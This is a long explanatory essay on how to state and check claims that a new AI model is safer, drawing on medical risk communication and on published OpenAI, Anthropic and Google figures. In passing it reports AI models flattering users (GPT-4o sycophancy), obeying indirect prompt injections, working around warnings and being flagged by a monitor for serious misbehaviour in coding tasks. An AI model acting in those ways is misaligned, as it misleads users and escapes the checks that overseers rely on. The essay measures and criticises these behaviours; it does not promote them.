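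prompts per model = 7.85 × [p0 × (1 − p0) + p1 × (1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the two numbers come from the 5% level and the 80% power.

| Baseline failure rate | To detect a halving | To detect a cut of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 4,700 | 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.01% | 470,000 | 2.2 million |

Each tenfold drop in the baseline failure rate requires about ten times as many prompts, because the test has to collect roughly the same number of failures. Detecting a halving takes about 47 failures from the old model and 23 from the new one, so the number of prompts needed is roughly 47 divided by the baseline rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.135%, that is about 35,000 tasks, so OpenAI's 54,218 were enough. Detecting a cut of a quarter would have required about 160,000.

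Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails, detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 1,600 prompts instead of 4,700. Developers rarely know in advance how much the two models' failures overlap, but they can estimate it from a pilot test.

Official guidance covers part of this. The US standards agency NIST opened a draft guide for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was written for a group of nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators can use a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough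 items, but it excludes red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, which together make up most of what a developer needs for a relative safety claim.

### Prompts and runs that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Several coding tasks may come from one project, where a single misconfigured permission could cause a flag in each. If the serious flags in OpenAI's replay came in groups of four, with a single cause for each group, the standard error would double. The interval for the failure ratio would then run from 0.21 to 1.05, which includes 1, or no improvement.

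Clumping can be that strong in practice. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A common remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single cases to estimate the uncertainty. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) advises resampling at the highest level that is independent, such as the customer instead of the page. This may not be enough when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

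Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group, so ten answers to each of 500 prompts are not 5,000 independent cases. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds. If the developer wants the overall rate and has a fixed number of runs, using new prompts is usually better than repeating old ones.

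Repeats are more useful for finding which prompts a model fails. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model by Meta. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%.

How to treat repeated runs depends on what the claim covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. Accuracy on the broader set needs a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on the broader set. Like accuracy on the exact questions, Apollo's limit of 0.015% applies only to what was tested, which was one simulated task with one explanation in the prompt, however many times Apollo ran it.

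The choice of grader adds uncertainty too. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they did not account for the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt.

### Picking the best of many categories

OpenAI's monitor sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories. The 107 serious flags average about five per model per category, and with counts that small, large differences often arise by chance. Suppose two equally safe models each average five flags in every category. The chance that the new model has at most half as many flags as the old one in a given category is about 18%. If the categories are independent, the chance that this happens in at least one of the 11 is about 89%, so a developer who searched them for a good headline would usually find a category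 where flags had at least halved.

Significance tests don't solve this on their own. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%. Comparing many models causes the same problem, because K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models give 15 comparisons (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

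The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. These corrections control false positives, but the best category's percentage will still tend to be exaggerated. It is safer to name the main comparison before the test, as OpenAI's researchers did for some of their forecasts.

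Williams and colleagues also corrected for the number of behaviours when they searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, they could rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. For a single kind, the threshold would have been about 0.002%.

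### "No significant difference" and "equally safe"

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "performs comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to GPT-5.5 Instant on all but two categories of disallowed content. A test can fail to find a difference because the models are equally safe or because the test was too small. With 500 prompts per model and a 1% baseline failure rate, a test would miss a doubling about three quarters of the time. Treating every such result as "comparable" gives developers an incentive to run small tests.

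*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, is more careful with a similar result. Models with an added policy for adapting to the user failed a basic safety check in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not significant. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the policy had no effect, was 0.116, or 0.579 after Holm's correction. The study doesn't claim that the policy made the models less safe, or that it was harmless. The failure ratio is 6, and the log method gives an interval from 0.74 to 49, so the data are compatible with anything from 26% fewer failures with the policy to 49 times as many. The ends of this interval are rough because one group had only a single failure.

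To claim that two models are equally safe, a developer should decide before the test how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also compares a model with itself to check how often the method finds a difference where none exists.

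Meeting this standard requires far more data than finding "no significant difference". Suppose the limit is a 25% increase in failures and the models are equally safe. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the failure ratio stays below 1.25, the developer needs about 315 failures from each model, or about 31,000 prompts per model at a 1% baseline failure rate. A developer with fewer prompts can still publish the interval and, if its upper end is a ratio of 2, write "we found no significant difference, but the new model could fail up to twice as often".

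## Giving the absolute change beside the relative one

"50% fewer failures" can describe a model that used to fail once in ten cases or one that used to fail once in a million, even when the developer has tested enough prompts to be confident in the figure. A well-known example from medicine shows what can happen when the public hears only the relative figure.

### The 1995 pill scare

In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, a potentially life-threatening blood clot, compared with the previous generation. Many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, reports an estimated 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year.

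The risk of a clot did double in the studies behind the warning, from about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pill to 2 in 7,000 on the newer one. The absolute increase was 1 in 7,000, or 0.014 percentage points. The European Medicines Agency later estimated a risk ratio between 1.5 and 2.0, or 10 to 20 extra clots for every 100,000 women who take the newer pill for a year. One in 7,000 is about 14 in 100,000, which is within that range if the original figures were also for one year.

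*Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2008) puts the cost of the extra abortions to the National Health Service at about £46 million. The 2009 article puts it at £4–6 million, citing the same source. Divided by 13,000 abortions, the first figure is more than £3,500 each and the second roughly £300 to £460, so "£46 million" is probably a misprint of "£4–6 million" with the dash left out.

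Both articles say that the absolute figures would have prevented the panic. That's plausible but hard to prove, because the committee also announced its warning at an emergency meeting with the media, which could have frightened people whatever numbers it used.

### How the format affects readers

Experiments can separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the circumstances in which people see them. In 2011, Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies that gave people the same risks or risk reductions in different formats. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reports that the participants were health professionals and consumers, and that the two groups responded in much the same way.

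The reviewers expressed each effect in standard deviations, which allowed them to combine studies with different questionnaires. In this table, a positive number favours the format named first:

| Comparison | Better understood | Seemed larger | More persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction or absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction or number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
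| Absolute reduction or number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The effect size of 0.66 is the most relevant result for a press release. If opinions are normally distributed, the average person who saw the relative reduction was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the absolute one. The 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.81, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

People found the relative reduction more persuasive than the absolute one. They understood the two about equally well, but the interval for the difference in understanding runs from −0.39 to 0.43, which allows for a moderate difference in either direction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a later guide for writers of patient decision aids, says that relative formats reduce understanding.

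None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do, and none included policy makers. The reviewers stopped searching for studies in October 2007 and rated the evidence as moderate in quality. The studies were about medicine, so the size of the effect may differ for people choosing an AI model.

Doctors, like patients, can misunderstand relative risk reductions. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand what a 25% reduction in breast cancer deaths from screening meant. Most of that third thought screening would save 250 women in every 1,000. The best estimate is about one, because deaths fall from roughly 4 in 1,000 to 3.

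Giving the failure rates before and after seems to work better than giving either the absolute or the relative change. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* cites a review in which people judged effects more accurately from the percentages with and without treatment than from a relative reduction, at least when they also saw the baseline risk. An AI developer always has both percentages, so it can report them without collecting more data.

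### The dispute over vaccine efficacy

Absolute figures can also mislead. In the argument over Covid-19 vaccines, they misled people as badly as relative figures had in the pill scare.

*COVID-19 vaccine efficacy and effectiveness* (Olliaro, Torreele and Vaillant, April 2021) reports the relative and absolute results of five vaccine trials side by side. The baseline is the share of unvaccinated participants who fell ill.

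| Vaccine | Baseline | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 0.9% | 95% | 0.84 points |
| Moderna | 1.4% | 94% | 1.2 points |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | 1.0% | 90% | 0.93 points |
| Johnson & Johnson | 1.8% | 67% | 1.2 points |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | 1.9% | 67% | 1.3 points |

Pfizer's vaccine has the largest relative reduction but the smallest absolute one, while AstraZeneca's has the largest absolute reduction and ties for the smallest relative one. The rankings reverse mostly because unvaccinated participants in AstraZeneca's trial were about twice as likely to fall ill as those in Pfizer's. At AstraZeneca's baseline of 1.9%, Pfizer's 95% relative reduction would have been an absolute reduction of 1.8 percentage points, well above AstraZeneca's 1.3.

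Olliaro and colleagues explained this. They complained that companies and journals left out the absolute figures because they look less impressive, which biases how people interpret the results. Brown (2021) had made the same accusation two months earlier in *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials*.

Correia and Matias (2021) argued in *COVID-19 vaccines* that an absolute reduction, and the number needed to treat derived from it, describe the population in a trial rather than the treatment. They called comparing treatments by their absolute reductions "the actual reporting bias", because trials always differ in baseline risk. They said doctors should instead apply the trial's relative reduction to the baseline risk of their own patients, as the GRADE guidelines also instruct.

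Olliaro and colleagues' own figures support this advice. When Johnson & Johnson counted all cases instead of only those confirmed by a central laboratory, the baseline rose from 1.8% to 2.4%, but the relative reduction stayed at 66% to 67%. In Israel's mass vaccination campaign, the Pfizer vaccine reduced illness by 94%, nearly the same as in the trial, but the absolute reduction was 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.84 in the trial.

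The failure ratio stays constant only for some kinds of cause, as the Russian roulette example showed, so Correia and Matias go too far when they call the relative reduction an intrinsic property of a treatment. Their evidence is that statins, blood-pressure drugs and aspirin have similar relative effects in high-risk and low-risk patients. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* makes the more cautious claim that relative measures are more consistent on average.

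People on social media used the absolute figures to suggest that the vaccines hardly worked. Full Fact's *The Lancet didn’t say Covid-19 vaccines are only 1% effective* explains that the figures were low because few participants would have fallen ill even without a vaccine, and that the vaccines removed most of that small risk. Olliaro told Reuters that the vaccines were "good public health interventions".

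A vaccine's absolute risk reduction depends on how many people in the control group fall ill, so even a perfect vaccine will have a small one if few do. The Daily Herald's *Why Relative Risk Reduction, not Absolute Risk Reduction, is most often used*, a reprint of a Reuters article, describes a hypothetical trial with 20,000 people in the control group. A vaccine that prevented every case would have an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points if 4,000 of those people fell ill, but only 1 percentage point if 200 did. Claimants who sued AstraZeneca nonetheless contrasted the advertised efficacy of around 70% with an absolute reduction of "only 1.2 per cent", as The Conversation reported.

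### What each figure is good for

The relative figure usually carries over better from one setting to another, while the absolute figure shows how many more or fewer cases to expect in one setting. For the pill, the relative figure was accurate, but a woman couldn't judge from it how worried to be. For the vaccines, the absolute figure from a trial covered a few months in a particular place, so it was a poor guide to what the vaccine would do in a worse outbreak.

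The second problem is more serious for AI developers than for doctors, because developers choose how hard their tests are. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell by 45 percentage points on OpenAI's test of respect for warnings and by 3.56 points on indirect prompt injection. The first drop could be larger mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol failed that test so often. Customers can't work out how many failures they will avoid from an absolute change on deliberately difficult prompts, so they need the absolute change in ordinary use.

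A small absolute change can still matter if it applies to enough cases. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* discusses a review that associated eating a lot of fruit and vegetables with a 49% lower risk of colorectal cancer. Critics calculated that, at a baseline risk of 2%, fewer than 1 person in 100 would benefit. Yet the same reduction could prevent about 680,000 cases a year worldwide.

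A large relative change can also matter very little. The same article reports that heart inflammation was 3.75 times as common as usual in people aged 12 to 39 in the three weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination, but this amounted to only 6 extra cases per million doses. The formula given earlier, d / (r − 1), gives a baseline of 6 / 2.75, or about 2 cases per million.

### Number needed to treat

The number needed to treat is the reciprocal of the absolute difference, so it turns a small fraction into a whole number. When the treatment does harm, the same calculation gives the number needed to harm, which was 7,000 women for the pill.

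For AI models, the counterpart is the number of tasks per failure avoided. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra had 39 fewer serious flags than Sol in 54,218 tasks, or one fewer for about every 1,390 tasks. A team that gives the model 100 tasks a day would avoid one serious flag about every two weeks by switching from Sol to Astra, if its tasks resemble those in the replay.

The number of tasks per avoided flag is as uncertain as the difference used to calculate it. With 73 flags and 34 flags, the 95% interval for the difference is 39 ± 1.96 × √107, or about 19 to 59 flags. That is one avoided flag per 2,900 tasks at worst and one per 910 at best.

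If the interval for the difference includes zero, the number needed to treat can't be given as a simple range. Suppose a new model has between 3 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 tasks than the old one. At best, it avoids one failure per 333 tasks, and at worst, it adds one per 1,000. Between these limits, the number of tasks per failure avoided rises from 333 to infinity, where the models fail equally often, and then the number of tasks per extra failure falls from infinity to 1,000. In this case, the developer should report the difference itself.

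In the Cochrane review, people understood the number needed to treat less well than either alternative. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* cites a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a drug was beneficial regardless of its number needed to treat, and some of those who disagreed had misread the number. The study recommended against using it with the public. People may find the number difficult partly because a smaller one means a better treatment.

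The same review found that people compare rates more easily when the rates share a round denominator, such as 100 or 1,000. One serious flag per 743 tasks for Sol and one per 1,595 for Astra are harder to compare than 135 and 63 per 100,000 tasks. The rates per 100,000 also show how many flags remain, which the figure of 1,390 tasks per flag avoided does not. A developer could use that figure to help a customer decide whether to pay for an upgrade, but the two rates are clearer in an announcement.

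### The rules medicine adopted

*Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* describes a Canadian study that included 22 advertisements reporting changes in patients' outcomes. Half gave the relative reduction, but none gave the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat. Readers who knew how could have calculated the missing figures from other data in 41% of the advertisements.

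Several bodies now ask for both figures. CONSORT is a checklist that many medical journals require for reports of clinical trials. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that it recommends reporting relative and absolute measures together. The 2025 edition of CONSORT keeps this recommendation for yes-or-no outcomes.

The US Food and Drug Administration's final 2023 guidance on advertising to consumers recommends that companies also give the absolute figures when they state a benefit or risk in relative terms. The guidance isn't legally binding.

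Under the British drug industry's code of practice, companies must never cite relative risk without absolute risk, but they may cite absolute risk alone. This rule would have improved the pill warning but would not have helped with the vaccines, where the absolute figure was the misleading one. The CONSORT approach of reporting both figures is therefore a better model for AI developers.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

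A customer, regulator or insurer may care less about the failure rate than about how many failures will happen. The calculation is

expected failures = failure rate in real use × number of cases

Dividing the new model's total by the old model's gives

change in failures = failure ratio × change in volume

If the failure rate per task halves but people use the model for three times as many tasks, the number of failures is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. The developer can truthfully report "50% fewer failures per task" while its incident team handles 50% more incidents.

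A model that fails half as often as another causes fewer failures in total only if it handles fewer than twice as many tasks. This break-even point is the reciprocal of the ratio of the failure rates. Astra's rate of serious flags was 0.47 times Sol's, so its total would exceed Sol's if it handled more than about 2.1 times as many tasks. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.31 to 0.70, so the break-even point could be from 1.4 to 3.2 times as many tasks.

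Releasing the model can still be worthwhile if total failures rise, because the extra tasks also bring benefits. If people would otherwise have done those tasks with a less reliable model, there may be fewer failures overall. But a safer model can encourage people to give it riskier work, such as tasks that need access to email or payments. The failure rate in real use then rises along with the volume, and multiplying the old rate by the ratio measured in tests will underestimate total failures.

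### When a test ratio applies to real use

Developers usually know the failure ratio from a test and want the new failure rate in real use. If the older model's rate in real use is known, the obvious estimate is

new rate in real use = failure ratio on the test × old rate in real use

Suppose the old model fails 20% of the time on a difficult test and 0.4% of the time in real use, and the new model fails 5% of the time on the test. The failure ratio is 0.25, so the new model's estimated failure rate in real use is 0.1%. The test can be much harder than real use and still give an accurate estimate, as long as it raises both models' failure rates by the same factor, which is 50 here. If the factor were 50 for the old model but only 20 for the new one, the new model's actual failure rate in real use would be 0.25%, a cut of 38% instead of 75%.

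The overall factor can differ from the tested one because the test covers only some of the ways the model fails, while the overall ratio weights each kind of failure by its share of the old model's failures. Suppose 60% of a company's security failures come from indirect prompt injections and 40% from employees giving the model too much access. If Astra's ratio of 0.056 held for the injections and nothing else changed, the overall ratio would be 0.6 × 0.056 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, so the company would have 57% fewer failures, not 94%. If the other failures doubled because employees trusted the new model more, the reduction would be only 17%.

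A ratio that stays the same across several sets of prompts may also carry over to others. In the August comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on user-flagged conversations, representative conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the difficult prompts but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. Someone who applied Luna's 60% to ordinary factual questions would expect 40% of the old errors to remain, when the actual share was about 70%.

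A stable ratio is still indirect evidence, because all three sets were tests. A better check is to compare a test result with the same behaviour in production, which OpenAI has done at least twice.

### Sycophancy in the test and in ChatGPT

A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 because of this behaviour, then trained GPT-5 to avoid it. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI measured the result in two ways. Offline, it gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic answer. Online, it randomly sampled responses to real users in early A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one.

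| Measurement | Reduction from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Offline score (0.145 → 0.052) | 64% | 36% |
| Online, free users | 69% | 31% |
| Online, paid users | 75% | 25% |

The test predicted the direction and approximate size of the improvement, but slightly underestimated it. The underestimate is reassuring because OpenAI had trained the models against a sycophancy score on similar conversations. If the models had only learned to do well on that score, the offline result would probably have looked better than the online one.

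The match is less close than the three percentages suggest. The offline test's prediction of a 64% reduction was 11 points below the 75% result for paid users, but it implied that 36% of the sycophancy would remain, over 40% more than the 25% that OpenAI found. A customer planning for the remaining failures would notice that gap. The measures also differ slightly, since the offline figure scores the level of sycophancy and the online figure is how often it occurred. OpenAI called the online figures preliminary and gave no intervals for them.

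OpenAI also didn't say how common sycophancy was among real users of either model. If 10% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic, a 69% cut eliminated sycophancy from about 7 in every 100 responses. If 0.1% were, it did so for about 7 in every 10,000. Britain's drug industry code would not let a company advertise a 69% reduction without this information.

### A regression that appeared only offline

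In the August 2026 update, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with realistic but adversarial simulated users, and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. On self-harm, Sol's share was lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's by a statistically significant margin. In online experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

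OpenAI built the simulated conversations around its existing models' failures, which normally favours a new model, so the regression is harder to dismiss. The conversations may still exaggerate a weakness that real users seldom trigger.

The online experiments may also have been too small. OpenAI's account of them gives neither the number of conversations nor the rate of undesirable responses. If one message in a million is an undesirable response about self-harm, a developer would need about 24 million messages from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, according to the sample-size formula for two models. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would need about 240,000 from each.

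Most experiments would not detect a doubling from one in a million to two in a million, but a service that sends a billion messages a day would produce 1,000 more such responses every day. For a failure this serious, the offline regression is a reason to examine real conversations more closely. For example, reviewers could check a large sample of conversations that mention self-harm instead of a random sample of all conversations. If one message in 1,000 is about self-harm, the failure rate within that sample would be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and the developer could detect a doubling with about 24,000 messages per model.

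## Writing a claim and checking someone else's

Once a developer has run a fair test with enough failures, two sentences can hold nearly everything a reader needs:

> In *the test*, *the new model* did *the unwanted thing* in *p1* of *the cases*, compared with *p0* for *the old model*. That is *X*% fewer (95% interval: *L*% to *U*%), or *D* fewer per *1,000 cases*.

OpenAI published enough about its replay of coding tasks to fill every blank:

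> In a replay of 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees, an AI monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour in 63 of every 100,000 tasks, compared with 135 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 53% fewer (95% interval: 30% to 69%), or 72 fewer per 100,000 tasks.

The two rates matter most. If there is room for only one clause, "serious flags fell from 135 to 63 per 100,000 coding tasks" lets readers work out both the 53% reduction and the difference of 72 flags per 100,000 tasks. Mentioning the monitor tells readers that an AI model decided what counted as a failure. A footnote can give the other details, including how the developer chose the tasks, how often the grader is wrong about each model, and the interval for the difference (roughly 35 to 109 fewer flags per 100,000 tasks).

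The sentence is only as good as the decisions behind it, and a developer can make those in this order:

1. Define the failure, and count it against something the models can't influence, such as prompts or scenarios with a set number of attempts.
2. Choose prompts without looking at which ones the older model failed. To detect a halving, the test needs about 47 divided by the baseline failure rate.
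3. Write down the main comparison, so that nobody can search the categories for a better headline later.
4. Run both models on the same prompts with the same grader, and have people check a sample of the grader's decisions about each model.
5. Calculate the ratio, the difference and their intervals.
6. Report any category that got worse in the same terms as the ones that got better.

### Which measure to lead with

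The best headline figure depends mostly on how often the two models fail.

| Situation | Lead with | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail in less than about 10% of cases | Failure ratio, worded as "% fewer failures" | Both rates, per 1,000 or per 100,000 cases |
| Failure rates between about 10% and 90% | Both rates and the percentage-point difference | Failure ratio |
| Both models fail in more than about 90% of cases | Both success rates | Success ratio, and the share of cases that still fail |
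| The new model is worse | Failure ratio, in the same form as for improvements | Percentage-point difference |
| The attacker gets several attempts | Failure ratio for a stated number of attempts | Both rates for a single attempt |
| The analysis separates several factors | Failure ratio calculated from the model's predictions | The assumed mix of prompts, and the odds ratio for technical readers |
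| The new model never failed | Number of cases, and an upper limit of 3 divided by that number | The old model's failures and cases |
| The old model never failed but the new one did | Both counts | Percentage-point difference |

The 10% and 90% cutoffs are rough guides. Between them, "fell from 64% to 19%" is easy to understand without further arithmetic. When the failure rate is very high, a model that "succeeds twice as often" may still fail nine times out of ten, and readers should be told that too.

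The table covers how to word a claim. A customer who wants to predict failures on a different set of prompts should make one estimate with the failure ratio and another with the success ratio, since neither ratio reliably stays the same from one set of prompts to another.

### Wording that readers can take two ways

The percent sign causes the most common confusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports absolute changes in safety results with a plain percent sign, as in "+0.10%". If the old rate was 5%, readers could take the new rate to be 5.1% or 5.005%. Google's cards from August and September 2026 avoid this ambiguity by using "pp", for percentage points.

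A similar mix-up probably appears in a public record of AI incidents. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025) says the model "generates 4.1% more unsafe text" than its predecessor. Google usually reports changes in percentage points, so the original figure was probably 4.1 percentage points. If the baseline were 5%, for example, a 4.1% increase would bring the rate to 5.2%, while a rise of 4.1 percentage points would bring it to 9.1%, an 82% increase.

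"Three times fewer" normally means a third as many, or 67% fewer. Some readers dislike the phrase because a number can't literally fall by more than 100%. "A third as many" means the same thing and avoids this objection. "Three times more" is worse, because some people take it to mean three times the old number and others four times. Prepositions also matter, since a fall *to* a third of the old number is a 67% reduction, while a fall *by* a third is a 33% reduction.

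"200% safer" has no settled meaning. Suppose the old model fails 3% of the time. If safety means the number of cases per failure, 200% more is three times as many, so the new model fails 1% of the time. If the writer meant "200% as safe", it fails 1.5% of the time. If safety means the success rate, the claim is impossible, because tripling a 97% success rate would put it above 100%.

"Twice as safe" also doesn't say which failure was measured. Compared with Sol, Astra obeyed 94% fewer indirect prompt injections, worked around warnings 70% less often and received 53% fewer serious flags. "Twice as safe" roughly fits the last result and understates the other two. A single figure for all three would depend on how the writer weighted them.

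"Up to" lets a writer report only the best result. OpenAI could have advertised "up to 60% fewer factual errors" for GPT-5.6 Luna, although errors fell by only about 30% on two of the three sets of prompts.

### GPT-4: 82% less likely and 40% more likely

A reader can check a published claim by first finding out what counted as a failure and what the developer divided by. The next step is to find the two failure rates, or two different measures from which to calculate them. The choice of prompts, the grader and the number of failures come last, because they matter only if the claim has a clear meaning.

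When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said on its product page that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests and "40% more likely to produce factual responses". These figures are on different scales, because the first is a failure ratio of 0.18 and the second is a success ratio of 1.40. A reader who compared 82% with 40% would probably think that GPT-4 had improved about twice as much on disallowed requests as on facts.

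OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a second measure for factual accuracy. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on internal tests designed to be adversarial. If the 40% describes the same comparison, then 19 points is 40% of GPT-3.5's success rate:

- GPT-3.5's success rate: 19 / 0.40 = 47.5%
- GPT-4's success rate: 47.5% + 19% = 66.5%
- error rates: 52.5% for GPT-3.5 and 33.5% for GPT-4
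- failure ratio: 33.5 / 52.5 = 0.64, or 36% fewer errors

The factual improvement was about a 36% cut in errors, which is comparable to the 82% because both are reductions in failures. The cut could be between 34% and 39% if OpenAI rounded both figures to the nearest whole number. GPT-4 still got about a third of the questions wrong, which nobody could tell from "40% more likely". The calculation fails if the two figures had different baselines, which is possible because OpenAI's chart of the factual tests includes three earlier versions of ChatGPT.

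In each case, OpenAI used the wording that gave the larger number, whether or not it meant to. The same change in percentage points is a larger percentage of a smaller starting rate, so describing the outcome that was rarer with the old model always gives the larger number. On the factual tests, the rarer outcome was a correct answer, at 47.5%. On disallowed requests, it was almost certainly a failure, because the scale of OpenAI's chart ends at 50%. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40% of those requests, an 82% cut would leave 7.2%, and OpenAI could have written that GPT-4 was 55% more likely to behave correctly. If GPT-3.5 had answered 10%, the same cut would have made GPT-4 only 9% more likely to behave correctly.

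The technical report has the same mixture in a single sentence. Next to the 82%, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, "29% more often". A success rate can rise by 29% only if it starts at 77.5% (1 / 1.29) or lower, so GPT-3.5 must have failed at least 22.5% of the time. If it failed exactly that often, GPT-4 would never fail, and if it failed 50% of the time, where the chart's scale ends, GPT-4 would have 29% fewer failures. The claim therefore fits any reduction in failures from 29% to 100%. The chart also shows two models from the GPT-3.5 family, and OpenAI didn't say in that sentence which one was the baseline.

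The third result in that passage is the easiest to check. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text, OpenAI found toxicity in 6.48% of GPT-3.5's responses and 0.73% of GPT-4's. Readers can calculate that the rate fell by 5.75 percentage points, a relative reduction of 89%. With the number of responses, they could also calculate a confidence interval.

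### Claude 2: "2x better"

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Claude 2* described the new model as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. The company had used an automated test to score both models on a large set of harmful prompts, and regularly checked the results by hand. Three readings treat the result as a comparison of two failure rates. The last two columns show how often Claude 2 would have given a harmful response under each reading.

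| Reading of "2x better" | If Claude 1.3's rate was 10% | If Claude 1.3's rate was 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many harmful responses | 5% | 30% |
| Half the odds of a harmful response | 5.3% | 43% |
| Twice as many harmless responses | impossible | 20% |

The last reading fits the wording best, because the announcement counts harmless responses. But it would mean that Claude 1.3 gave harmful responses at least half the time, which would be surprising for a model already on sale. "Half as many harmful responses" is the more likely meaning.

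Anthropic may have measured something other than a failure rate. If the automated test gave each response a harmfulness score, "2x better" could mean that the average score halved. Such a ratio depends on where the scale starts. Average scores of 4 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 become 5 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 11, and the improvement shrinks from 50% to 40%. The figure could also come from direct comparisons in which the grader preferred Claude 2's response twice as often as Claude 1.3's. A model could achieve that by refusing more politely, even if it did harm just as often.

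Anthropic reported the model's capabilities more clearly in the same announcement, giving the new and old scores on a Python coding test (71.2%, up from 56.0%), grade-school maths (88.0%, up from 85.2%) and part of the bar exam (76.5%, up from 73.0%). Giving both percentages for the safety test too would have ruled out most of the readings above.

### Gemini: point changes without a baseline

By contrast, Google's Flash model cards make the measure clear, but readers can't see how large the change is relative to the starting rate. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind reported that violations on its text safety test rose by 1.17 points and concluded that the model "performs similarly" to Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) reports that violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points and describes this as a slight regression.

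| Assumed old rate | New rate after +1.17 points | Failure ratio | New rate after +5.4 points | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.67% | 3.3 | 5.9% | 11.8 |
| 5% | 6.17% | 1.23 | 10.4% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 21.17% | 1.06 | 25.4% | 1.27 |

"Similarly" would be fair for the bottom row but badly wrong for the top one. "Slightly" is harder to defend. The old rate can't have been below zero, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have violated the policies in at least 5.4% of the multilingual test. The increase alone is about one extra violation per 19 cases. If the violations were mostly mild, as Google DeepMind says its reviewers found, "slightly" may refer to their severity rather than their number.

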